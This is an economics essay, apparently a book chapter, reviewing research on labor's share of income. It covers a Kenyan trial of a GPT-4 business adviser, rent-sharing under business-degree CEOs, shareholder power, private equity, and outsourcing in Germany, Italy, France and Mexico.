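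Labor's share is hard even to define for firms this small, because much of the owner's income is pay for the owner's work. Evidence from the United States is less favorable. Kaplan and Raimondi cite Project GATE, a randomized program that offered free training to people interested in running a business. It raised business ownership and employment at first, but there was little evidence of lasting gains.

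### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

AI advice is far cheaper than a consultant. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) gave Kenyan business owners an AI adviser that cost a few dollars per person. They built it on OpenAI's language model GPT-4, and owners messaged it on WhatsApp.

The researchers recruited 640 owners through Facebook advertisements. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for one year. Their businesses included restaurants, poultry farms and internet cafés. Monthly profits ranged from about $15 near the bottom of the sample to about $340 near the top. Four in five owners had never used generative AI, according to the researchers' article *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

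Half of the owners, chosen at random, got the adviser. For each question, it gave three to five suggestions and explained the benefits of each and how to carry it out. Its instructions described the kind of business it was advising so that it would suggest, for instance, borrowing from relatives rather than raising venture capital. The other half got a standard business guide. Owners reported their own results, and people who receive help may exaggerate to please the researchers. Because both groups received something, exaggeration was less likely to explain a difference between them.

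Otis and colleagues combined weekly and monthly revenue and profit into one index, using four surveys in the two months after the adviser became available. They also split the owners by how well their businesses had done before the trial, as planned in advance. The table gives the estimates from the paper's 2024 version, in standard deviations of the index.

| Owners | Effect of the AI adviser | 95% range |
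|---|---|---|
| All | +0.05 | −0.06 to +0.16 |
| Weaker half | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Stronger half | +0.19 | −0.02 to +0.38 |
| Gap between the halves | 0.27 | 0.06 to 0.48 |

The average effect could be zero or a modest gain. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, as published in *Management Science*, puts the loss for the weaker half of performers at nearly 10% and the gain for the stronger half at over 15%. The loss has better statistical support, because its range excludes zero while the range for the gain just includes it. The published abstract says only that strong performers "may have benefited."

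Weak businesses often recover on their own, which makes the Belgian results harder to interpret. This recovery does not bias the estimates from Otis and colleagues, because they compared weak businesses that had the adviser with equally weak ones that did not.

### Why the same advice helped some owners and hurt others

In the 2024 version of their paper, Otis and colleagues thought weak performers did worse because they asked for help with harder problems. They dropped that explanation in the published version, where they reported that weak and strong performers asked similar questions and got similar advice but chose to follow different suggestions.

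David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that weaker owners were more likely to follow generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising, while stronger owners tended to pick suggestions that fitted their own business.

A price cut can reduce a shop's profit. Suppose a shop buys a product for 80 shillings and sells it for 100. If it lowers the price to 90, its margin on each sale halves from 20 shillings to 10, and it has to sell twice as many to earn the same amount. That might be worth trying for a shop with spare stock and customers who compare prices, but it would mostly reduce profit for a shop whose real problem is a bad location. An adviser that does not know which kind of shop it is advising can recommend the cut to both.

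The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the gap, because the researchers randomly assigned access to the adviser but the owners decided which suggestions to follow. Owners who chose generic suggestions may also have had less cash, or less time to carry out anything more complicated.

The published results cover revenue and profit, but not hiring, pay or labor's share. Two months would also have been a short time for hiring to change. In Mexico, firms offered consulting had no more workers than firms in the control group in 2010, more than a year after it ended.

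### Newer trials

The Kenyan trial ended in November 2023 and used GPT-4, which is now an old model. A newer adviser might ask about a shop's costs before recommending a price cut, which would help the weaker owners most. But if owners have trouble choosing and carrying out advice, better suggestions may not be enough. No trial of a newer AI adviser seems to have reported hiring or pay.

In *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026), students who practiced with an AI tool called Vantage scored 67.6% on their business plans, compared with 60.5% for those who did not. The comparison covers 52 students, only 16 of them in the control group, and the difference is barely statistically significant. The researchers graded only the plans, though better plans may lead to better businesses.

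The other trial followed businesses, but the advice was about AI and did not come from an AI adviser. In *Mapping AI into Production*, researchers from INSEAD and Harvard worked with 515 fast-growing startups. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, every startup received technical training, access to advanced models and credits to pay for them. The treated startups also learned how other firms had reorganized their work around AI. They found 44% more uses for AI and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the control group.

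As in Kenya, the top firms, here the most successful tenth, gained the most. The treated startups' demand for labor did not change, and their demand for outside investment fell by 39.5%. If headcount stayed the same while revenue rose by 90%, pay would have to rise by 90% to keep payroll's share of revenue constant. Such a large raise is hard to imagine, so that share probably fell. This is weaker evidence about labor's share of value added, because young startups often spend more than they earn, and their revenue can nearly double with a few new customers.

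### Weak firms in Belgium and Kenya

Productivity rose more at the weaker clients in Belgium, while the weaker businesses in Kenya ended up worse off. One likely reason is that consultants do more than make suggestions. In Mexico, they had to diagnose each firm's problems and help carry out the solutions. Kenyan owners had to do most of that themselves, and the weaker ones probably did it less well. Holtz mentions some evidence that adding human coaches to AI advice helps.

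The firms were also very different. Even weak clients of Belgian strategy consultancies could typically spend hundreds of thousands of euros on advice, and they had managers who could question a bad recommendation. The owner of a one-year-old food stall in Kenya might have had nobody to ask. AI decision support in a large company could therefore work more like consulting in Belgium than like the AI adviser in Kenya. No trial has randomly assigned similar firms to human or AI advice, so we can't tell how much of the contrast comes from the adviser and how much from the firms.

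Price also affects who gets advice. Even with most of the cost covered, the Mexican firms that accepted the offer had twice as many employees as those that declined and were already more than twice as productive. An AI adviser that costs a few dollars can reach the firms that would have declined, including those least able to tell good suggestions from bad ones.

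## When a new kind of manager or owner stops sharing profits

In the trials of business advice, the owner who got the advice stayed in charge and decided what to do with any gains. A new chief executive or owner may have different aims. Even with the same products, methods and customers, one manager may share part of a good year's profit with workers while another pays only what it takes to keep them.

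A simple bargaining formula keeps information and goals apart:

pay = outside pay + s × (value added per worker − outside pay)

Each worker earns outside pay, which is what they could earn elsewhere, plus a fraction s of the value added that remains after outside pay. If value added is $100,000 per worker, outside pay is $50,000 and s is 0.2, each worker earns $60,000 and labor's share is 60%. If better information raises value added to $110,000, pay rises to $62,000 and labor's share falls to 56.4%. If value added instead stays at $100,000 and a manager cuts s to 0.12, pay falls to $56,000 and labor's share falls to 56%. Labor's share falls by about the same amount in both cases, but better information raises pay by 3.3%, while the lower s reduces it by 6.7%.

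In *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing*, Acemoglu, He and le Maire (2025) found what looks like a lower s at firms that appointed chief executives with business degrees. Within five years, pay at these firms in the United States was 6% lower than at comparable firms, and labor's share was five percentage points lower. In Denmark, pay was 3% lower and labor's share was three points lower. Output, investment and employment did not rise. Acemoglu's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists the study as forthcoming in the *American Economic Review*, a leading economics journal.

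### Business managers in the United States and Denmark

Acemoglu and colleagues use "business manager" to mean a chief executive with any business degree, from a bachelor's to an MBA. Their US data combine biographies of chief executives at about 9,900 listed companies with Census Bureau records of payroll, sales and individual earnings. Their Danish data cover private-sector firms with more than five employees from 1995 to 2011, and include value added and hourly wages.

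During the years studied, 1,300 American and 2,366 Danish firms appointed a business manager for the first time. The comparison firms had other kinds of managers throughout. The estimates allow for different trends across industries, regions and firm sizes.

The headline figures are for the fifth year after the appointment, and the effects on pay and labor's share grew over time. The table gives the average effect over the years after the appointment, which is closer to how the Belgian study measured the effect of consultants. The 95% ranges come from the paper's standard errors.

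| Outcome | United States | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings per worker | −3.7% (−6.4 to −0.9) | −2.3% (−3.5 to −1.0) |
| Earnings of workers who stayed | −4.7% (−6.4 to −3.0) | −1.3% (−2.2 to −0.5) |
| Payroll as a share of sales | −1.3 points (−2.4 to −0.1) | not reported |
| Labor's share of value added | not measured | −2.4 points (−4.2 to −0.7) |
| Revenue | −1.0% (−8.6 to +6.6) | −2.5% (−6.5 to +1.5) |
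| Employment | −2.3% (−8.3 to +3.7) | +0.5% (−2.0 to +3.1) |
| Return on assets | +0.9 points (0.0 to +1.9) | +0.8 points (−0.1 to +1.7) |

Few workers' pay fell in dollars or kroner. Pay kept rising under business managers, but more slowly than at the comparison firms. The records follow individuals, so a change in the mix of workers cannot explain this result. Workers who stayed at the American companies lost more than the average.

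Acemoglu and colleagues calculated the five-point fall in labor's share in the United States from payroll's share of sales, because the Census records do not include value added. Payroll's share of sales averaged 26% and was 1.7 points lower in the fifth year. They round that to a 7% fall, apply it to a typical labor share of 65% and round the result up to five points. Without the rounding, the fall is about 4.3 points.

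It is also less certain that output failed to rise in the United States than the headline result suggests, because the range for revenue includes increases of more than 6%. The Danish estimate is more precise, with a change in value added of −0.6% and a range from −3.5% to +2.3%.

After a business manager took over, the share of the original workforce that had left was about four percentage points higher in the United States and five points higher in Denmark. The best-paid workers were among the most likely to leave, although they lost the least pay if they stayed. In the paper's supplement, Acemoglu and colleagues put the American pay loss at 3.2% for the top quarter of earners and between 4.7% and 7.4% for the other three quarters. Firms replaced those who left with people of similar pay and education, so they do not appear to have been trying to get rid of expensive staff.

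Shareholders gained. Dividends and share buybacks at the American companies were higher by 1.6% of assets after five years, and stock returns rose by about 5% around the appointment. The business managers earned 2.5% more than other chief executives in the United States and 9.7% more in Denmark, after adjusting for the firm and the manager's experience.

### Ruling out other causes

Pay, revenue and employment followed similar paths in the two groups of firms during the five years before the appointment. This makes it less likely that firms appointed business managers because pay was already slipping. The check is more informative than it would be in Belgium, where the matching algorithm forced the earlier paths to be parallel. It is weaker for labor's share in the United States, where Acemoglu and colleagues mention a "pre-existing downward trend" in a footnote and concede that they cannot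 rule out an effect of zero once they allow for such trends.

Any change of chief executive might affect pay, so the researchers also looked at firms that replaced one non-business manager with another. Pay changed by −0.4% in the United States and +0.7% in Denmark. Pay also did not fall at Danish firms when a college graduate replaced a manager without a degree. Economics degrees had no similar effect, so neither turnover nor education in general explains the result.

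Pay did not recover in either country after business managers left, although labor's share rose somewhat in the United States. A recovery might be expected if business managers hold pay down, but firms that went back to a non-business manager were often doing badly, which may have hidden it. The change may also be permanent, since American companies kept stressing shareholder value and cost-cutting in their annual reports after the business manager had left.

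A firm in trouble could both replace its chief executive and hold down pay. To exclude such cases, Acemoglu and colleagues looked only at successions that followed a retirement at 62 or older or, in Denmark, a death. The 276 Danish retirements and 14 deaths gave much the same result as the full sample, with pay 3% lower and labor's share 3.8 points lower after five years. In the United States, pay was 5.2% lower in the fifth year, but the estimated average effect over the period ranges from −7.4% to +1.4%. Even after a retirement, the board still chooses the successor, and it may choose someone because it wants to keep costs down.

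They dealt with that choice by using an instrumental variable, which is something that affects who gets the job but is assumed to affect later pay in no other way. Their instrument was the share of outside directors who had business degrees before the old chief executive retired. A board where half the outside directors had such degrees was about 29 percentage points more likely to appoint a business manager than a board where none did. If pay then grew 2% less at companies with the first kind of board, the implied effect of each appointment would be 2% divided by 0.29, or about 7%. The actual estimate is 6.8%, with a range from 3.0% to 10.6%. Payroll's share of sales fell by 2.8 percentage points.

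This method fails if directors with business degrees hold down pay no matter whom they appoint. Acemoglu and colleagues checked whether pay had grown more slowly at companies with such directors before the retirement, and found no sign of it. But the check is imprecise for pay. Their estimates imply that a board made up entirely of such directors lowers later pay by about 3% compared with a board that has none, while the corresponding difference in pay growth over the four years before the retirement could be anywhere from −6.3% to +6.5%. For labor's share, the check is precise enough to rule out an earlier difference as large as the later effect. Even so, directors may be able to hold down pay only after a long-serving chief executive leaves, which a comparison of earlier years could not detect.

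The board method gave unstable results in Denmark, where the sample was smaller. A different instrument, the spread of business managers among similar firms in the same region and industry, gave estimates about 50% larger than the main ones in both countries. Something that changed both hiring and pay across such a group of firms could produce the same pattern, although the results held up when Acemoglu and colleagues allowed each group its own trend.

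### Who shared the gains from exports

The study's best evidence on rent sharing comes from surges in foreign demand. Suppose German imports of pumps from countries other than Denmark double. A Danish firm that has long sold pumps in Germany will probably export more, while a firm that sells its pumps in Norway will not. The managers didn't cause the surge, so the change in pay that follows shows whether they share a windfall with workers.

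Acemoglu and colleagues predicted each firm's exports from the products it had sold and the countries it had sold them to. Under non-business managers, export growth that raised value added per worker by 10% raised hourly wages by 1.7%. Under business managers, the estimated rise in wages was close to zero, although output, profit and employment responded much as they did under non-business managers. When exports fell, neither kind of manager cut wages. Business managers therefore held pay down mainly by not raising it in good years, which fits the gradual growth of the main effects.

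They overstate the precision of the estimate for business managers by calling it a precise zero. For a surge that raises wages by 1.7% under other managers, the 95% range for the wage change under business managers is −1.1% to +1.5%. The difference between the two groups is still statistically significant.

Firms that switched to a business manager show a smaller contrast. Before the switch, a surge that raised value added per worker by about 10% raised hourly wages by 3.4%. Afterward, a surge of the same size raised them by 1.7%. By these figures, rent sharing halved, although the paper says it "ceases" after the switch. The remaining pass-through of about 0.16 is within the range of 0.05 to 0.2 that the paper gives for most earlier studies. The drop in the response of hourly wages is not statistically significant at the usual level, but the drop in the response of annual earnings, from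 5.0% to 2.0%, is clear.

The American results point the same way, but exports matter less to those companies. Neither group's pay response is distinguishable from zero, although the difference between them is.

### How much of the national decline this explains

The proportion of workers at listed American companies who had a business manager rose from 35% in 1989 to 55% in 2016. Multiplying that 20-point rise by a five-point fall in labor's share gives one point, about a fifth of the decline since the 1980s. The supplement's figure is 16%, which is closer to the result from unrounded numbers. For Denmark, the estimate is 0.27 points, or 7% of the decline from 1997 to 2009. The American calculation assumes that private companies changed as much as listed ones, but the data cannot show whether they did.

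Acemoglu and colleagues also attribute a fifth of the slowdown in American wage growth to business managers. That estimate is hard to believe, because they convert an 8.4% pay loss among workers who stayed for five years into 1.7% a year and assume that the slower growth never ends. After 27 years, pay under a business manager would be more than a third lower than elsewhere, and labor's share would have fallen by far more than five points. If the loss stops at 8.4%, the spread of business managers lowered average pay by 1.7% in total, or about 0.06% a year, which is roughly 4% of the slowdown.

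### Large shareholders and private equity

Owners can change how a firm treats workers without replacing its managers. *Shareholder Power and the Decline of Labor* (Falato, Kim and von Wachter, 2022) studies institutional investors, such as pension funds and mutual funds, that hold at least 5% of a company. A large shareholder has more reason than a small one to press managers for higher returns, because it keeps more of the gain. Between 1980 and 2014, the average stake held by these investors in listed American companies tripled to over 20%.

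Using Census records for 1982 to 2015, they found that a ten-point increase in these stakes was associated with 2.1–2.5% lower employment and payroll at each workplace. Shareholder returns rose, while productivity fell at first and showed no gain after two or three years. The job and payroll losses were associated with investors that seek influence over managers, such as activist funds. For index-tracking and short-term investors, the association with jobs and payroll was weaker and, if anything, positive.

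Companies that attract large investors may differ from others. The Chicago Fed's *Shareholder Power and Workers' Labor Market Outcomes* (2025), a summary of later work by the same researchers, describes a comparison of two groups of companies that partly addresses this problem. Institutions raised their total stake by more than five percentage points within a year in both groups, but the increase went to large holders in only one. Employment and payroll fell by 2–2.5% in that group relative to the other. Investors still chose which companies to buy into, and may have picked those where they already expected cuts.

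In *The Labor Market Impact of Shareholder Power*, Falato, Gallego and colleagues (2024) followed individual workers and found that, over the next six years, they lost a total of 10% of one year's earlier pay, on average. Someone who had earned $60,000 a year would lose $6,000 in total, or about 1.7% of pay each year. The highest-paid person at each company, usually the chief executive, lost far more, at 63% of a year's pay, according to the Chicago Fed summary. Powerful owners apparently took rents from executives as well as from ordinary workers, whereas business managers earned slightly more than their peers.

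The effect on labor's share is less clear than the effect on workers. The 2022 paper attributes about a quarter of the national decline to large shareholders, and the Chicago Fed summary attributes 38%, or 2.6 points, by the end of 2023. But employment and payroll fell by about the same percentage, so average pay at the affected workplaces hardly changed. If output per worker was also unchanged in the long run, labor's share at those companies should have stayed about the same. The 38% figure comes from counting the whole fall in payroll as a fall in labor's share, as though output had not shrunk along with the workforce. Falato, Kim and von Wachter report that payroll was lower relative to revenue in sectors where large shareholders owned more. This evidence is more direct, but it covers only broad sectors.

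In a private equity buyout, an investment firm takes control of a company, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aims to sell it at a profit. In *Private Equity, Jobs, and Productivity*, Davis, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2014) found that employment at the acquired companies fell by only about 1% over two years relative to comparable companies, but job creation and job destruction together exceeded those at the comparison companies by 14% of employment. Total factor productivity rose and earnings per worker fell.

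Most of the productivity gain came from closing less productive workplaces and opening more productive ones. Buyouts therefore seem both to improve the business and to make pay less generous. If value added per worker also rose, labor's share fell both because pay was less generous and because each worker produced more. But Davis and colleagues (2025) later found that the effects vary "tremendously" with credit conditions, the private equity group and the type of buyout, so the average is a poor guide to any one deal.

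### Why pay rose in Belgium but fell in Denmark

Average pay rose by 2.7% at Belgian firms that hired consultants and fell by 2.3% at Danish firms that appointed business managers. The 95% ranges are far apart, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The results for labor's share conflict much less. At the Danish firms, labor's share fell by an average of about 3.2% in relative terms, which is inside the wide range implied by the Belgian figures.

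Pay differs partly because a chief executive has years to decide on raises, while most of the Belgian consulting ended within a year. A manager who gives slightly smaller raises each year can open a gap of several percent without announcing a cut. Consultants can recommend smaller raises, but the managers who remain have to keep giving them after the consultants leave.

The two studies also measured pay differently. The Danish records follow the same workers over time, but some of the Belgian rise could come from a change in the mix of workers.

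The studies also test different things because their comparison groups differ. Acemoglu and colleagues compared business managers with other managers, while the Belgian study did not take managers' education into account. Many large clients may already have had business-trained executives. If so, consultants would have had little effect on these firms' goals, because the firms had already adopted the goals consultants might have brought.

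National wage-setting rules probably matter too. More than 80% of Danish workers had a collective agreement, but for most of them the industry agreement set only minimum pay, and managers negotiated actual pay within the firm. That left business managers room to hold back raises. Belgium's rules may have left them less room, and Acemoglu and colleagues say that countries with centralized bargaining still need study.

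American companies that appointed business managers already paid more than similar companies, and Belgian firms that hired consultants already paid far more than the typical firm. The Belgian result therefore does not simply reflect a lack of rents for employers to take from workers.

### New information and new goals

Acemoglu and colleagues think business schools changed what managers aim for. From the 1970s, many schools taught that a company exists to maximize value for shareholders, and later that good managers remove every unnecessary cost. In Denmark, managers who earned their business degrees after 1980 lowered pay by 3.6% and labor's share by 5.5 points within five years, compared with 1.1% and 0.8 points for managers with older degrees. American companies also wrote more about shareholder value and cost-cutting after appointing a manager with a business degree, although the increases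 were small, at 0.08 and 0.06 standard deviations.

Output did not rise under business managers, nor did they take greater advantage of a surge in exports, as we would expect if they had mainly brought better methods. It is easier to explain why workers didn't get raises by a change in whom the managers were trying to benefit.

It is less clear that the schools instilled these goals. People who care less about sharing profits may be more likely to study business, and a board that hired them would then get the same results whatever they had learned. The 2022 version of *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing* used the influence of role models on Danish students' choice of degree to test this, and concluded that the education itself had the effect. The 2025 version leaves the question to a companion paper.

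Information can also lower workers' pay without changing a manager's goals. A manager who has always wanted to keep labor costs down may hold back raises after learning that rivals pay 5% less for the same job. In the bargaining formula, the manager's estimate of outside pay falls and s stays the same. American companies that appointed business managers already paid above the norm, so some of the effect could have come from this kind of comparison.

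A company's goals can also change without a new manager. Acemoglu and colleagues name consulting as the other main source of ideas about shareholder value and lean companies, and suggest studying its effects on pay. Average pay did not fall at the Belgian companies that hired consultants. But a client that asks an adviser, human or AI, only for lower labor costs has already chosen its goal, and better information will help it pay workers less.

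## Outsourcing: what happens when jobs move to a contractor

A company that wants cheaper cleaning can pay its cleaners less, or it can stop employing them and hire a contractor. The same people may then do the same work for a new employer. *Cutting hours through outsourcing* (Godechot and Lojkine, 2026) cites figures showing that contractors in Germany employed fewer than a tenth of cleaners and security guards in 1975, but almost 40% of cleaners and 30% of guards by 2008.

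The bargaining formula shows why moving to a contractor can lower a cleaner's pay. Suppose she could earn $30,000 elsewhere and works for a bank with value added of $100,000 per worker. If the bank pays her that $30,000 plus 5% of the value added above it, she earns $33,500. A cleaning contractor sells little except its workers' time, so its value added might be $32,000 per worker. With the same 5%, it pays her $30,100, about 10% less, because it has much less value added to share.

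The bank could have offered $30,100 itself, but large employers find it hard to pay some employees so much less generously than others. Goldschmidt and Schmieder (2015), in *The Rise of Domestic Outsourcing*, point to collective agreements and workers' sense of fairness, which both narrow pay gaps within a firm. A contractor's staff usually have a different collective agreement or none, and contractors compete fiercely on price.

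### Separating the accounting from the loss

Outsourcing lowers the client's labor share even if nobody's pay changes. Suppose a firm with value added of $60 million and pay of $39 million outsources work that cost it $6 million in pay. The contractor charges $5.4 million, pays $5.2 million of that in wages and keeps $0.2 million.

| | Value added | Pay | Labor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm before outsourcing | 60 | 39 | 65% |
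| Firm after outsourcing | 54.6 | 33 | 60.4% |
| Contractor | 5.4 | 5.2 | 96.3% |
| Firm and contractor together | 60 | 38.2 | 63.7% |

The client's labor share fell by 4.6 points, but the share for the two firms together fell by only 1.3. The workers lost 0.8, or 13% of their pay, with 0.6 going to the client and 0.2 to the contractor. The rest of the fall in the client's share, more than three points, came from moving wages into the contractor's accounts. If the contractor had charged 6 and paid it all out in wages, nobody would have lost anything, but the client's labor share would still have dropped to 61.1%.

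The national labor share includes both the client and the contractor, so outsourcing lowers it only if workers lose income overall. Studies that look at one firm's accounts have trouble telling such a loss from pay that has moved to the contractor. This is a small concern for the Belgian consulting study, because clients bought more services, though they used less temp-agency work.

*Outsourcing Policy and Worker Outcomes* (Estefan, Gerhard and colleagues, 2026) reports average labor shares from the 2019 Mexican census of 98% at staffing firms, 47% at manufacturing plants that hired all their workers directly, and 22% at plants that outsourced everyone. A plant with no employees would have a labor share of zero by the usual definition, so the 22% must include an estimate of what the staffing firms' workers earned. The accounting effect therefore cannot explain that figure. The plants that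 outsourced everyone were larger than the others and may have used more machinery, so the gap between 47% and 22% does not measure how much outsourcing cut pay.

### The same job with a new employer

To measure the loss, Goldschmidt and Schmieder searched German social security records for groups of workers who left a large employer together and appeared the next year at a separate business providing food, cleaning, security or logistics services. If a bank's cooks all leave its payroll and appear at a newly registered cafeteria, the bank has probably outsourced its canteen. They compared these workers with similar people whose jobs stayed in-house.

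Wages in the outsourced jobs fell by 10–15% relative to wages in jobs that were not outsourced. A change in the mix of workers cannot explain the fall, because the same people did much the same work in the same place before and after outsourcing. As a check, Goldschmidt and Schmieder compared what individual workers earned at service contractors with what they earned at other employers, and found almost the same gap.

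They then tested whether the loss came from rents. Some employers pay everyone more than other employers would, and researchers can estimate this premium by following people who change jobs. If workers who move from firm A to firm B typically take a 10% cut, and those who move the other way get a similar raise, firm A pays a premium of about 10% over firm B. By this measure, the outsourced workers' new employers paid about 10% less than their old ones, enough to explain the whole wage loss. Workers also lost more when their old employer had paid a high premium. Employers that paid above the market rate or had a collective agreement were more likely to outsource, as one would expect if they wanted to stop sharing rents with some of their staff.

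### Job losses in Italy

The German method misses anyone who lost their job soon after the transfer, because it only finds workers who were still with the contractor when the next year's records began. *The Consequences of Domestic Outsourcing on Workers* (Daruich, Kuntze and colleagues, 2024) avoids this gap by using Italian records, in which employers must give the reason a job ended, and one of the listed reasons is the transfer of part of a business to another firm. The records cover workers in all kinds of jobs, from janitors to software developers.

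A year after the transfer, outsourced workers earned about €5,000 less than similar workers who had never been outsourced, a loss of 23%. After five years the loss was still about 10%. Job loss was the main cause. The outsourced workers' employment rate was 22 percentage points lower after one year and almost eight points lower after five. Over the five years they lost about €13,500 in present value, two thirds of their annual pay before the transfer.

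Daruich and colleagues applied the German method to food, cleaning, logistics and security workers in Italy and found a total loss of 11% of a year's pay over five years. When they used employers' stated reasons instead, they found a loss of 45% for the same kinds of workers. The German study may therefore also understate the loss, though probably by less, because Italian firms have an unusual reason to outsource.

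An Italian company that wants to lay off many workers has to show a labor court that business is bad and that it cannot place them elsewhere in the firm. It doesn't need the court's approval to transfer them to a contractor, and workers who refuse to go can lose their jobs. Some contractors opened in the year of the transfer and closed soon afterward. Others offered part-time or temporary jobs to people who had held full-time or permanent ones. Outsourced workers were also more likely to resign.

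The losses were concentrated at firms with low value added and high labor shares. These firms had few rents to withhold, so the German explanation fits them poorly. The average outsourcing firm's revenue had fallen three or four years earlier, but it had been unable to shrink its workforce until it outsourced. Many of these firms seem to have used outsourcing to get around the layoff rules.

A struggling employer might have cut jobs or pay even without outsourcing. To check this, Daruich and colleagues chose comparison workers whose employers had similar falls in revenue, and the estimated losses hardly changed. Other troubled firms evidently found ways to cope that did less harm to their workers.

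Software developers and consultants earned slightly more after the transfer, while cooks earned much less. Contractors in software and consulting may make better use of specialists' skills, in which case outsourcing can raise both productivity and pay.

### Fewer hours in France

German records do not include hours worked, so a fall in daily pay could mean a lower hourly wage or a shorter working day. Godechot and Lojkine used French records, which do include hours, to follow 4,558 private-sector workers through 764 cases of outsourcing to catering, cleaning and security contractors between 2005 and 2019.

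Outsourced workers' annual earnings fell by about 10% compared with those of similar workers and were still that much lower seven years later. Their hourly wage fell by only 1–2%, and in some years and some versions of the analysis the change was not distinguishable from zero. They worked 1 to 1.5 fewer hours a week and 3 to 10 fewer days a year, which accounted for almost all of the lost earnings. Women and migrants lost more than men and French-born workers.

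Ten interviews with managers, employees and union representatives suggest how this happens. Clients regularly invite contractors to bid against each other for a site. The industries' collective agreements require the winner to take over the employment contracts of the previous contractor's workers at the site. Bidders commonly lower their price by planning fewer hours there. A "mobility clause" lets contractors move staff around a large area, which gives contractors leverage over workers who object. The remaining workers have to clean the same building in less time, or the building gets dirtier.

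Few of these workers wanted shorter hours. Employees in the three industries worked an average of 31.4 hours a week in 2019 and would have liked to work 34.4 at their current hourly pay. Godechot and Lojkine interviewed a cleaner, a single mother, who earned €1,000–1,200 a month working 22 hours a week for two employers. She said a recent 10% increase in her hourly wage was "not much", but an extra seven-hour Sunday shift made a difference to her.

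Cutting hours can lower labor's share without changing hourly pay. If a contractor gets the same cleaning done in 90 hours instead of 100, output per hour rises by 11%. With the hourly wage unchanged, the cleaners get none of that gain and their total pay falls by 10%. If the cleaning gets worse, the client receives a poorer service, and productivity rises by less than 11%.

The French study probably understates job losses, for the same reason as the German one. It counts only groups of at least six workers who were all employed by the contractor at the end of the following year. Even so, the outsourced workers in the study were more likely to spend a whole year on unemployment benefits with no earnings.

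### The workers who stay behind

The client's remaining employees may gain if the firm has more profit to share among fewer people. *The Effect of Outsourcing on Remaining Workers, Rent Distribution, and Inequality* (Deibler, 2021) tested this on 260 cases in which German firms removed at least 75% of their jobs in an occupation.

Five years later, the remaining workers earned 6% more than similar workers at firms that had not outsourced. They were also 7.5 percentage points less likely to have left, which suggests that the higher pay was not compensation for a worse job. Workers below the firm's median wage gained 8.3%, and those above it gained 4.6%.

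The gains appeared only at firms with a collective agreement. At firms without one, the remaining workers' earnings fell by 3% in the short term but showed no lasting change. Deibler concludes that firms with agreements had to offer their workforce something in return for accepting the outsourcing. Unions can also limit outsourcing directly, for instance through terms in their agreements.

Raises like these could more than offset what the outsourced workers lose. At the outsourcing firms Deibler studied, about one in seven workers left in the outsourcing, which is close to the share of pay that moves in the example. If the 33 of pay that stays with the client rises by 6%, the workers who stay gain about 2, more than the 0.8 that the outsourced workers lost. Total pay at the two firms would then be 40.2, and labor's share would rise to 67%. If the pay that stays with the client instead fell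 by 3%, labor's share would drop to 62%. Outsourcing can move income from one group of workers to another as well as from workers to owners.

The 67% is hard to explain, though. In the example, the client saves 0.6 by outsourcing and then spends 2 on raises, so it would have been better off keeping its cleaners. Either outsourcing brings gains that the example leaves out, or some of these firms were about to raise pay anyway. Deibler found no support for the idea that higher productivity explains the raises. The second explanation is possible because firms choose when to outsource, and those doing well may be more willing to reorganize.

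### Output and labor's share in the whole economy

Outsourcing can also help firms grow. *Outsourcing, Inequality and Aggregate Output* (Bilal and Lhuillier, 2021) studies French firms from 1996 to 2007, when spending on outsourced labor rose from 6% to almost 11% of the national wage bill. Contractors paid 14% less than other firms, after adjusting for differences between workers. When cheaper outsourcing led a firm to raise outsourcing's share of its labor spending by one percentage point, its revenue rose by about 9%.

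Godechot and Lojkine found that hourly pay hardly fell, perhaps because they followed only people who moved in a group with their jobs. The 14% gap comes from Bilal and Lhuillier, who compared all the workers at a wide range of contractors, including call centers and temp agencies. A contractor may find it easier to offer a new recruit low pay than to cut the wage of someone who moved with their job.

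To estimate the effect on the whole economy, Bilal and Lhuillier built a model in which a productive firm has to raise wages to attract more workers, because its managers have limited time for recruiting. A contractor recruits the workers instead and rents them out at a fixed price, so the firm can expand without raising its own wages. They estimate that outsourced workers are about half as productive as in-house ones, but contractors make up for this by recruiting far more cheaply.

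The results of *Outsourcing, Inequality and Aggregate Output* have changed a good deal between versions. The table includes an early draft and three versions from the National Bureau of Economic Research's working-paper series. The summaries of the early drafts include no figure for service workers' earnings.

| Version | Change studied | Output | Earnings of low-skill service workers | Labor's share |
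|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early draft | Growth of outsourcing, 1997–2007 | +1% | – | −3 points |
| October 2021 | Growth of outsourcing, 1996–2007 | +3% | – | −0.7 points |
| November 2022 | Growth of outsourcing, 1997–2016 | +6% | −1.5% | Little change |
| March 2025 | Growth of outsourcing, 1997–2016 | +2% | −0.5% | Largely constant |
| March 2025 | Outsourcing at its 1997 level, compared with a ban | +1.8% | −3.1% | Largely constant |

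All the versions find that outsourcing raises output, and the two later ones also find that it lowers the earnings of the service workers exposed to it. Other workers' earnings fell slightly in the 2022 version but rose by nearly 2% in the 2025 version.

The finding that labor's share stays constant is weaker than it looks because the 2025 model's assumptions almost guarantee it. In the model, new firms keep entering the market until profits only just cover the cost of starting up. Any extra profit from outsourcing therefore disappears, and the gains go to workers.

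The 2022 version let profits rise. As outsourcing grew, the pay of service workers whom producers still employed directly fell from 76% to 74% of what they added to revenue, so they got a smaller share of the rents. Bilal and Lhuillier still found little effect on the national labor share, because many service workers had moved to contractors, which pay out most of their value added in wages. This reallocation pushes the labor share up, while the growth of superstar firms pushes it down by moving business toward firms with low labor shares.

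### Mexico's ban

Mexico's law requires firms to give their workers 10% of profits, so some rent sharing there is compulsory. Estefan and colleagues describe how companies used outsourcing to avoid it. A business could put its profits in a company with no employees and its workers in a second company with almost no profit to share. In another scheme, a staffing firm registered workers at the minimum wage and paid the rest of their pay as vouchers and bonuses, which reduced its social security contributions and the workers' future pensions. The outsourced share of manufacturing employment rose from 7% in 2000 to 21% in 2021.

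In April 2021 Mexico banned firms from outsourcing their core work and gave them about three months to move outsourced core workers onto their own payrolls. Firms could still outsource specialized services such as cleaning, catering and security, so the ban did not cover most of the kinds of jobs in the German and French studies.

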